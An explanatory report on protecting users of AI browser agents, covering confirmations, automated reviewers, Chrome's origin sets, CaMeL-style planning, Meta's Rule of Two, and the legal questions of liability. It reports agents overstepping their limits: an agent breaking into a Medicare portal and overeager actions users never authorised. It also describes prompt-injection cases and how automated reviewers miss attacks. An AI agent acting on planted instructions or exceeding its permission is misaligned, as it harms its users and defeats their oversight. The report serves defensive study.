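Partway through a coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6 percent) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline reflects approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many similar requests.

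The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, and shell commands are harder to read than an order for $97. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making automatic review the default. People shopping with a browser agent may therefore do much better than 13.6 percent. If they did no better, confirmations would leave 4.4 of Operator's five serious errors.

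Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported the same habit in their own work. They said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A product that asks less often after many quick approvals may therefore be responding to the user's fatigue rather than their trust.

People who tire of prompts also switch them off. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with coding and file agents. In 80 of them, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for example by showing a command but not which files it would change.

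Studies of browser agents are smaller and measure other things. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people checked the work of computer-use agents. With an improved display of the agent's steps, they found errors faster, but when they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent had been right.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) looked at why users step in. Some corrected a wrong click or an ignored price limit, and some took control before a step they couldn't undo. Others hadn't known what they wanted until they watched the agent work. People who asked for toothpaste, for instance, often named a brand only after they saw the agent choosing one. Someone who is away from the screen misses these chances to step in, and a question at checkout comes after the agent has made most of the choices.

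### Fewer and better questions

A good confirmation should make likely errors visible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain summary that includes the recipient, a color that shows how easily the user could undo the action, and buttons to approve the action, reject it or change its details. For the headphones, the agent might ask, "Order one wired pair, refurbished, for $97 including shipping, to your Elm Street address?" so that the user can object to any of those details. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticizes confirmations that ask only "Allow this action?"

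If the agent writes the confirmation summary, it may repeat its own misreading. Operator understated the bill for Fowler's eggs, and a confirmation with the same error would have misled him just as badly. Software that copies the total from the checkout page would avoid this if the site has a readable price field, but not if the site hides its fees.

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also recommends that the agent wait if the user doesn't answer. According to the AI Agent Index, a public catalog, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could in some cases continue without the feedback it had asked for. Waiting is safer, but it can leave an overnight task stuck at its first question. Futurism's *Double Agent* argues that an agent that needs a person present is of limited use for the work it is meant to automate.

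Batching reduces interruptions by letting the user approve several actions at once, such as sending eight draft replies. This works for similar, low-risk actions, but one wrong recipient is easier to miss in a list of eight. With a standing rule, the user decides in advance that the agent may, for example, archive newsletters without asking but must ask about anything involving money. The user then has to foresee the cases that matter, and if the rule is too broad, the agent will keep applying it without telling the user.

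An undo period lets the user check an action after the agent takes it. Some email services hold a message for several seconds so that the sender can cancel it, and a shop could likewise hold an agent's order for an hour. The user then only has to object to wrong actions instead of approving every one. But an hour's delay doesn't help someone who wakes up eight hours later, and undoing can't reverse a disclosure once the recipient has read the data.

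#### Magentic-UI

In *Magentic-UI*, Microsoft researchers Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source prototype that combines several of these ideas. The agent writes a step-by-step plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before work begins. In their example, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, and a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official one changes the website in the plan.

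Some evidence, again from coding, suggests that people take plans more seriously than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it submits, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. They may be refining their request rather than rejecting a dangerous plan, but they would generally have to read the plan to do that.

While Magentic-UI works, the user can watch its browser, take control and hand control back. If the agent has to change the plan substantially, it needs the user's approval again. The user can also list the websites the agent may visit, and it must ask before visiting any others.

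A component called ActionGuard decides when to ask the user about an action. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user has to approve file uploads, which are always irreversible, while scrolling never is and goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button is maybe irreversible, so a language model judges each click. This spares the user many pointless questions, but it leaves the difficult cases to the model, because starting a trial, sending a message and closing a pop-up are all clicks.

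The researchers were less systematic in deciding when the agent should ask for help. They told it to turn to the user for clarification or help only after its other attempts had failed, and they settled on this wording by trying out the system. Mozannar and colleagues note that there is no reliable data from which a system could learn when to interrupt someone. They also ran their standard benchmarks without a user and with every action approved automatically, so those scores measure the agent's ability, not the value of its safeguards.

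### Automated reviewers

Some agents use an automated reviewer that approves or blocks their actions in place of the user. The two best-documented reviewers come from coding agents, but OpenAI and Anthropic now use automated review more widely.

OpenAI's coding agent works inside a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can edit certain files but can't, for instance, reach the internet. It needs approval for anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review on, approval requests go to a separate model, which bases its decision on what the user asked for, the likely effect of the action and OpenAI's security policy. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has clearly authorized. If it blocks the action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user.

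*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask in the other three. A developer would therefore have had only three questions to answer instead of 720, few enough to read each one.

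Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code has two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no, and a slower step reasons about whatever the filter flags. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and leaves out the content the agent has read so that instructions planted in it can't reach the reviewer.

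An agent's actions are harder to review in a browser. A reviewer can tell what a command to delete a folder will do from the command alone, but it has to see the page to know what clicking a button will do. Seeing the page also exposes the reviewer to the same text that may have misled the agent.

#### The case for automated review

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated reviewer, which is a model, blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and this rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

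Anthropic also reports that among real coding sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because developers choose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work, which alone could produce such a difference.

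Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 720 injection attempts against agents with browser tools. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 percent succeeded without a reviewer and 5.83 percent succeeded with Auto-review. Against the Claude models, 0.09 percent succeeded without automatic review and none succeeded with it, so the low rate is mostly due to the models themselves. The test did not include either company's browser extension, and OpenAI updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

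#### Shared blind spots

A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. The same company may have trained both on similar data, so whatever led the agent to take a wrong action may also lead the reviewer to approve it. Auto-Review's small effect on GPT-6 Astra's remaining failures is consistent with the two sharing mistakes.

In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer model let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through. The human testers stopped only six of those, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked. The commands the reviewer missed were therefore also harder for people to catch. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. More attentive people would catch more, but they might still do worst on the commands the reviewer misses.

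Reviewers do worse on real mistakes than on invented attacks. Claude Code's reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 overeager actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, compared with 5.7 percent of artificial data thefts. The sample of overeager actions is small, so the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the work's history.

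OpenAI's reviewer blocked 90.3 percent of artificial cases of overeager behavior. Trębacz and colleagues don't consider it a guarantee of security. They warn that testers misled it into approving commands, and that it never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox. Anthropic advises users of Claude in Chrome to stay close or return to manual approval for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

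A reviewer can also check an action only against what the user has written. If a user who wants wireless headphones writes "Buy headphones under $100", even a perfect reviewer would approve a wired pair at $97, because it fits the instruction. The user could stop the order if the confirmation included the word "wired" and the user read that far.

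## Limits enforced outside the agent's model

Confirmations depend on the user noticing a mistake, and automated review depends on a second model detecting it. Another approach is to assume that the agent will sometimes be wrong or deceived, and to use ordinary software to restrict what it can do. If the browser isn't logged in to the user's bank, an agent that follows a planted instruction to open the bank's website reaches only a login page.

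*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on protecting groups of agents, calls such measures system-level defenses. Model-level defenses change the model itself, usually through further training. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that because models don't behave the same way every time, they can't provide the guarantees that system-level defenses can. OpenAI has written that the nature of prompt injection makes such guarantees "challenging".

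A fixed rule, such as "send nothing to any website except the shop", gives the same result for the same input every time, and no wording on a page can change it. But it can only refer to things that software can identify, such as a website's address, so it can't determine whether a purchase makes sense. A second model can attempt that judgement, but it will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker can look for the cases where it is. In many designs, a model decides which websites go on a list and software strictly enforces that list, even if the model chose badly.

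### Chrome's origin sets

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes Google's safeguards for Gemini in Chrome. It acknowledges that the planner, the model that reads pages and chooses the next action, is inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. The browser therefore limits which origins the planner can use.

For each task, a gating function sorts the relevant origins into read-only and read-writable sets. The agent may read pages from both, but it may click and type only on read-writable ones. The browser doesn't send the model anything from other origins, even if it appears in a frame on a permitted page, so the agent wouldn't see an advertisement from an unrelated company.

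In the headphones task, the shop would be read-writable, a review site would be read-only, and the user's mailbox would be in neither set. Suppose a comment on the review site tells the agent to open the mailbox and forward its contents. The planner may try to obey, but it can't add the mailbox to either set. Only the gating function can do that, and it doesn't receive web content, so the comment can't influence it directly. The agent also can't post the user's address on the review site, which is read-only.

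Limiting which websites an agent can read and write to can greatly reduce the number of ways data could leak. If a user is signed in to 20 websites, an unrestricted agent could carry data from any of them to any other, making 20 × 19 = 380 possible routes. If the agent can read only three sites and write to only one of those, two routes remain.

Opening a web address can also leak data, so a fixed check in Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, much like OpenAI's Safe Url. If a page redirects the agent to a new origin, a model checks whether that origin is relevant.

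#### The User Alignment Critic

Chrome also has a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action the planner proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so that a malicious page can't feed it instructions directly. If it rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user.

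Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its job is simpler. The critic should easily reject opening a mailbox during a headphones purchase. It would have more trouble if a planted review led the planner to choose a particular pair, because the user asked the agent to add headphones to the basket.

The browser enforces the origin sets by a fixed rule, but a variant of the critic decides whether a new origin is relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that decision holds up against malicious input. Relevance is harder to judge for vague requests such as "deal with my unread mail", where almost any website an email links to could be relevant.

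Origin sets also don't prevent harm within a permitted site. They should stop an attack like Zenity's on Atlas, in which a comment on X led the agent to message the user's WhatsApp contacts, because WhatsApp is unrelated to signing up for a newsletter. But if a review on the shop's own site contains an instruction to change the delivery address, the whole attack takes place on one read-writable origin. The critic, the confirmation, the model's own resistance, or a classifier then has to stop it. The classifier checks every page the agent sees for prompt injection and blocks actions based on content it judges malicious, but Parker concedes that it can't flag everything.

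The first version of the system tracked only the read-writable set. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini could read an embedded page from another site. The full design should hide such a page if it is irrelevant to the task.

Google tests the defenses with automatically generated malicious websites and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. Parker writes that the company will adjust the system to reduce "unnecessary friction", but doesn't report how many attacks succeed or how many tasks fail because the browser blocked something the agent needed.

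### Planning before reading

Chrome's planner still reads web pages. In a stricter design, which partly inspired Google's critic, one model writes the plan before the agent loads any untrusted content, and another model reads that content. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known version.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each action.

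For "buy headphones under $100", the privileged model might write this plan:

1. Search the shop for headphones.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the name, price, shipping cost and rating of each result.
3. Discard anything over $100 including shipping, and choose the best-rated pair that remains.
4. Add it to the basket and read the total.
5. If the total is under $100, order the pair to the address saved in the account. Otherwise, stop.

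Suppose a review tells AI agents to email the user's past orders to a stranger. The quarantined model reads the review and may be fooled, but it can't send email, and the plan contains no step that does.

The labels on data matter when the plan does include a risky step. If the user also asked the agent to email the receipt to their partner, an attacker might try to replace the partner's address with another. The new address's label would show that it came from a web page and not from the user's contacts, and the interpreter's policy could forbid sending the receipt there.

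The quarantined model can still return false information. A planted review could cause it to report a five-star rating for a poor pair of headphones, and the interpreter would then carry out the plan correctly but buy the wrong product. CaMeL also can't supply a requirement the user left out, such as wireless connectivity.

Researchers evaluated CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use defined functions for tasks such as sending email and reading a calendar. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in the benchmark and completed a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. Web pages are much less predictable than AgentDojo's functions.

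### When the next click depends on the page

In the headphones plan, "add it to the basket" may take several actions on a real website. The shop may ask the user to pick a color, then offer a warranty, then cover the page with a cookie notice. An ordinary browser agent looks at each page before deciding what to click, but CaMeL's planner never sees the page, so the agent gets stuck if the plan doesn't include a step for handling the cookie notice.

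Clicks are also harder to check than function calls. A function for sending email has a named recipient, which the interpreter can compare with its policy, but a click is only a pair of coordinates. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is at that spot. A rule about where the user's address may go is hard to enforce if the software can't tell which click sends the address.

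Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the user asks the agent to do whatever their landlord's latest email requests, the actions are specified in the email, which the planner isn't allowed to read.

#### Plans with a branch for each likely page

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. They reasoned that a good planner can anticipate most situations that might come up, even though nobody can predict exactly what a page will look like. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, writes one long plan with alternatives for those situations.

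At each branching point, a quarantined model describes the screen. Another quarantined model checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and returns true or false. The interpreter uses the result to choose a branch that the planner has already written. The planner never receives the screen contents or the result.

These plans for computer tasks average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's original plans on AgentDojo. About half the steps in a typical plan never run because they cover situations that don't arise. The planner also needed detailed instructions on how to check the screen and handle routine obstacles. On 60 tasks with three attempts each, the system completed 18.3 percent without these instructions and 58.3 percent with them.

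The design guarantees that injected text can't add an action to the plan, but page content can still influence which planned branch the interpreter takes. If an attacker deceives the model that reads the screen, for example through an advertisement, the agent may end up on a website the attacker chose. The researchers tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying structure and getting a second answer from an independent model, but their own attacks got past both countermeasures.

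CaMeL-NOVA also leaves out the policies on where data may go, because they don't work with clicks whose meaning depends on the screen. It therefore keeps only half of CaMeL's protection.

#### What the 57 percent means

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models on the original OSWorld benchmark.

| Model operating the computer | Tasks tried with the protection | Completed in a single attempt | Completed at least once in several attempts |
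|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) in five attempts |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) in five attempts |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 339 | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) in three attempts |

The 57 percent figure is for Claude with five attempts per task. With one attempt, it scored 28.4 percent. Counting the best of five assumes something can identify the successful attempt. That is reasonable on a benchmark that resets after every run, but an agent that tries five times to buy headphones could order five pairs. The single-attempt figure is more relevant for consequential actions.

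The 109 tasks seem to be the ones Claude completed without the protection. Adding the 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as passed by default gives 139 out of 369, which matches the 37.7 percent that the researchers report for unprotected Claude. If these are the same tasks, the protected agent completed 28.4 percent of them again in a single attempt. This somewhat exaggerates the loss, because an unprotected agent would probably also fail some of them on a second try. However, the researchers limited the unprotected agent to 15 steps. Its published score with 50 steps is 58.1 percent, so the baseline was weaker than it could have been.

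The results for UI-TARS, a small open model, allow a fairer comparison because they cover every task that the benchmark can score automatically. By the same calculation, UI-TARS completed 60 of the 339 tasks, or 17.7 percent, without protection and 15.0 percent with it. The reported improvement of up to 19 percent for small models compares three protected attempts with what appears to be one unprotected attempt. A frontier model also wrote the plans for the protected system, so the small drop doesn't show that isolation barely reduces performance.

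The planner mattered more than the model operating the computer. On the same 60 tasks, the three models in the table completed between 65.0 and 68.3 percent with five attempts. GPT-5 did best of the nine planners tried on a smaller set, completing 12 of 17 tasks. Newer models may write better plans and so reduce how much this protection lowers task completion, but the study did not include any model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

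The protection also increases the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, used for each task. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many as the unprotected agent. The researchers also adapted Fides, a Microsoft system in which the planner chooses one action at a time without seeing the page. That version used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent and completed 33.3 percent of the 60 tasks in a single attempt, compared with 41.7 percent for CaMeL-NOVA.

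The user can read and approve a complete plan before the agent does anything. A complete plan also lets the user run the screen-reading model on their own computer, so the company providing the planner never receives their pages.

Another way around the problem with clicks is to check the requests the browser sends to the website. Two clicks may look alike to software, but a request to view a basket differs from a request to place an order. ceLLMate, a research system that Foerster and colleagues consider a natural fit for browser agents, enforces rules on these requests. The websites supply the rules, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that this burdens web developers and works only if the rules are correct. They also suggest using a separate agent for each origin, which would keep the bank's page and the blog's comments out of the same context window but would still require a way to decide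 what information could pass between the agents.

### Separate profiles, allowlists and short-lived access

Users can already limit what their agents can reach. They can give an agent a separate browser profile with its own cookies, so that it can't use the sessions in their everyday profile. If the product supports it, they can restrict the agent to a list of permitted websites, called an allowlist. They can also sign in only for the duration of a task.

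In the headphones example, the agent's profile could be signed in only to the shop, with the shop and two review sites on the allowlist. A planted instruction to forward the user's mail would then fail even if the model were completely fooled, because the browser blocks the mail site and the profile isn't signed in there. But as with Chrome's origin sets, the agent can still do harm on the sites it is allowed to use.

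Short-lived access doesn't protect the user from malicious instructions that the agent reads while it is signed in. A malicious email can sit in the inbox until the agent starts a ten-minute session. Short sessions help mainly by reducing the number of other accounts open at the same time. Atlas users could get the same benefit by following OpenAI's advice to limit the agent to specific signed-in sites during a task.

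Limits are strongest when the agent can't change them. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a tool that has the operating system enforce a list of permitted resources from the moment the agent starts. It blocks sensitive files and keeps login credentials out of the agent's memory, and the model can't override it. The tool is meant for developers running agents on their own computers. Operating-system limits are less useful for a browser agent in a signed-in session, because they can't distinguish an email the user wanted from one an attacker wanted if both go through the same permitted website.

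Companies may want different limits for agents and employees. LayerX Security (2026) announced a product that can bar an agent from a sensitive website while letting the employee use the site normally. The product has to distinguish the agent's clicks from the person's, which the company says other security tools can't do. If it mistakes an agent for a person, it won't block the agent.

None of these sources measures how many tasks such limits prevent. How much the limits hinder an agent depends heavily on the task. For example, an agent limited to three shops can still compare their headphones, but it will miss a better price at a fourth.

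### Meta's Rule of Two

Separate profiles and allowlists leave open how much access is too much. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test based on three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with an empty context window, the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs, at a minimum, human approval or another reliable check.

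Meta's rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it covers more than theft. Willison's third condition is a way to send data out, while Meta's third property includes any change of state. An agent that can delete files but can't send them anywhere would have Meta's third property.

Meta gives examples of how to remove each property. A research assistant can browse freely in a sandbox that holds none of the user's sessions, so an attacker has little to steal. A coding agent with access to internal systems can read only material from trusted authors. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details asks for confirmation before every booking and opens only addresses from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself.

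Comparing headphones while signed out satisfies the rule, because the agent has no private data beyond the request. Buying them breaks it, because the agent reads product pages and reviews, uses an account with a saved card and places an order. The user could split the task by having a signed-out agent choose the pair, then giving only the product's name and price limit to a new session signed in to the shop. This keeps most of the untrusted text out of the session with the card, but that session still reads the seller's product page. A planted review could also have influenced which pair the first session chose.

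An agent can change its combination of properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It may still be carrying a planted instruction, but it can no longer send anything out. This works for writing a private summary but not for making a purchase, because the agent has to send a message to the shop at the end.

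Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of the risks deterministically. This is fair when software removes a property entirely, but less convincing when a confirmation replaces that restriction, because the protection then depends on the user reading it. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways a compliant design can fail, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

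The Rule of Two isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes either. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal could read the web and act on it, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that it held anyone's private data. It may therefore have complied with the rule while exceeding its permission.

Meta gives no figures for how many attacks the rule prevents or how many tasks it blocks. It concedes that some popular uses are hard to fit into the rule, such as background work where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. An agent that handles a user's email overnight is one example. Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually be able to give this approval, which would replace a fixed limit with another model's judgement.

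### When protection is worth the lost tasks

How much usefulness a user should give up for security depends on what the agent can reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each completed errand saves the user $5 worth of time and that a restriction lowers the completion rate from 60 to 45 percent. The restriction then costs 0.15 × $5 = $0.75 per attempted errand. If it would prevent a $1,000 loss, it is worth using if that loss would otherwise happen more than once in about 1,300 errands. For a $20 loss, the threshold is about once in 27 errands.

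By this reasoning, strict limits make sense for an agent signed in to a bank but may not for one comparing public prices. However, the data needed for this calculation is mostly missing. Foerster and colleagues measured the drop in completed tasks, but they used older models and a general computer benchmark. Nobody has published how often browser agents cause losses in ordinary use.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

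Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, took the strictest position in December 2025. In *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, it told heads of security that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*).

Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists several reasons for the pause from the report besides prompt injection, including lost credentials, company data sent to AI services, and agents booking the wrong flights. Employees might also have the browser complete their cybersecurity training. Gartner expected erroneous actions to remain a concern even after other risks were reduced, and wrote that organizations with a low risk tolerance might need to block the browsers for longer.

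In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, Gartner analyst Dennis Xu recommends following the block with pilots once the technology is more secure and reliable. The pilots would be limited to employees who understand AI well and to low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data or critical applications. Xu says these employees should watch the agent and stop it if it behaves strangely. In terms of Meta's rule, these pilots remove the agent's access to private data and add supervision.

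Critics of the advice argue that a ban won't work. LayerX head Or Eshed called telling people not to use AI browsers "a losing proposition" because "productivity always wins". Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable, and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser. Leland (2026) writes in *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line* that shadow AI, the tools employees use without their employer's approval, makes it harder for security teams to know what is already in use.

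These critics have commercial interests. LayerX sells protection for AI browsers, and Leland works for Island, which sells a browser for companies. But a ban is hard to enforce, and Rob T Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, also considers the productivity gains real. In ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, he questions whether a company's security can cope with an autonomous agent that has so much access.

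Researchers with no product to sell have given advice closer to Gartner's. Homeland Security News Wire's *Some Agentic AI Browsers Come with Major Cybersecurity Risks* quotes David Kohlbrenner, who co-wrote the University of Washington study, as saying that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", even for relatively savvy users whose browsers contain their credentials.

Gartner's later work pays more attention to managing browsers. A report quoted by LayerX Security warns that AI browsers often send sensitive data to the cloud unless someone deliberately tightens their settings and manages them centrally. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026) cites a Gartner forecast that 25 percent of organizations will supplement their remote access tools with at least one secure enterprise browser (a browser the employer controls) by 2028, up from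 about 10 percent. Gartner does not withdraw its advice to block AI browsers in either passage.

In December 2025, a company could keep out Atlas by blocking its installation. OpenAI now offers its agent through a Chrome extension and a cloud browser instead, so a ban would also have to cover extensions and online accounts. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) had already called the advice to block AI browsers futile because Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom were adding agents to software that employees use every day. A company that blocks every agentic browser may therefore still have agents reading its email.

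## Who authorised the purchase and who bears the loss

If a shopper's agent orders the wrong headphones, who pays for them depends partly on three permissions that are easy to confuse: the user's authority for the agent to act, the website's consent to an agent operating its pages, and the authorization the bank needs for the payment.

An order can have one of these permissions and lack another. Fowler gave Operator his Instacart login but never told it to buy eggs, and his card was still charged. A user can approve every detail of an order on a site whose owner has banned agents.

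Suppose three people each ask an agent to buy wireless headphones for under $100. One agent misreads a product page and orders a wired pair for $97. Another leaves a preselected $18 warranty in the basket, so an $89 pair costs $107. The third follows instructions planted in a review and has a $97 pair sent to a stranger.

### Contracts made by software

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Under the act, such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts these contracts if the law can attribute the program's action to the person bound by the contract. The drafters of the 1999 act mostly had preset programs in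 mind, but in their official comments they anticipated software that learns and suggested that courts could adapt the definition to it.

The act lets an individual cancel an order placed by mistake through someone else's automated system, if that system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no review page could use this rule. The rule fits the wired headphones order poorly, because the buyer's own software made the error and most shops show a summary before the final click. If that summary said "wired" and the agent ordered anyway, the shop can argue that it offered a chance to correct the order.

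Outside that rule, ordinary contract law applies. A buyer can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake if the shop caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The shop that sold the wired pair saw a normal order, so that buyer probably has to rely on the returns policy. The buyer with the warranty has a better case because the shop's preselected box led to the error. The stranger's parcel is a harder case because the user never wanted it, but the order came from the user's signed-in session and the shop may have had no reason to suspect anything.

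European buyers often don't need these arguments. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. The directive also requires express consent to extra charges, and a trader must refund any extra that was added through a preselected box. The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 contain both rules. The user can therefore return the wired pair, and the shop owes a refund for the warranty, whether a person or an agent overlooked the box. Cancellation is less useful for the stranger's parcel because the user has nothing to send back.

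### Whether the bank has to refund the payment

The US Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. Use counts as unauthorized if another person used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority means the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable for others to believe the person had permission.

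Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, defines an unauthorized transfer similarly but has a different exception. A transfer generally does not count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. A user who gives an agent a debit card and then regrets its purchases may therefore have no claim for an unauthorized transfer.

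The payments for the wired headphones and the warranty probably count as authorized, because in both cases the user let the agent use the account and received what the agent bought. The user can still dispute a credit card charge if the shop didn't deliver what it agreed to, but here it delivered what the agent ordered.

The stranger's parcel looks more like fraud, since an attacker caused the order and the user did not benefit. But the attacker never had the card, and the user's own software used it. Neither definition mentions AI agents, so the outcome is uncertain. The user's position would be much clearer if the attacker had used the agent to steal the card number and then placed the order personally, because that is ordinary card fraud.

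Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. A click on a confirmation prompt would give the bank better evidence, even if the user didn't read the prompt. EU and UK rules also require many online payments to carry an authentication code tied to the exact amount and payee, which the user may have to approve.

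A user whose bank refuses a refund might turn to the agent's maker. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 offer the service "as is" and cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap is $240, well above the price of the headphones. But the cap only limits how much a successful claim can recover and doesn't entitle the user to a refund.

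### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is about the website's consent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop from the user's own Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. Amazon alleged that Comet instead made its activity appear to come from Google Chrome, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

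In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. A company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information. It must also show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

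Perplexity argued that its users, not the company, accessed Amazon's servers. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, which AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon does have a commercial interest in what shoppers see, but its security concerns aren't groundless, because Comet had several of the weaknesses that Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in browser agents.

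District Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon in March 2026, finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, required Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon and destroy its copies of Amazon's data.

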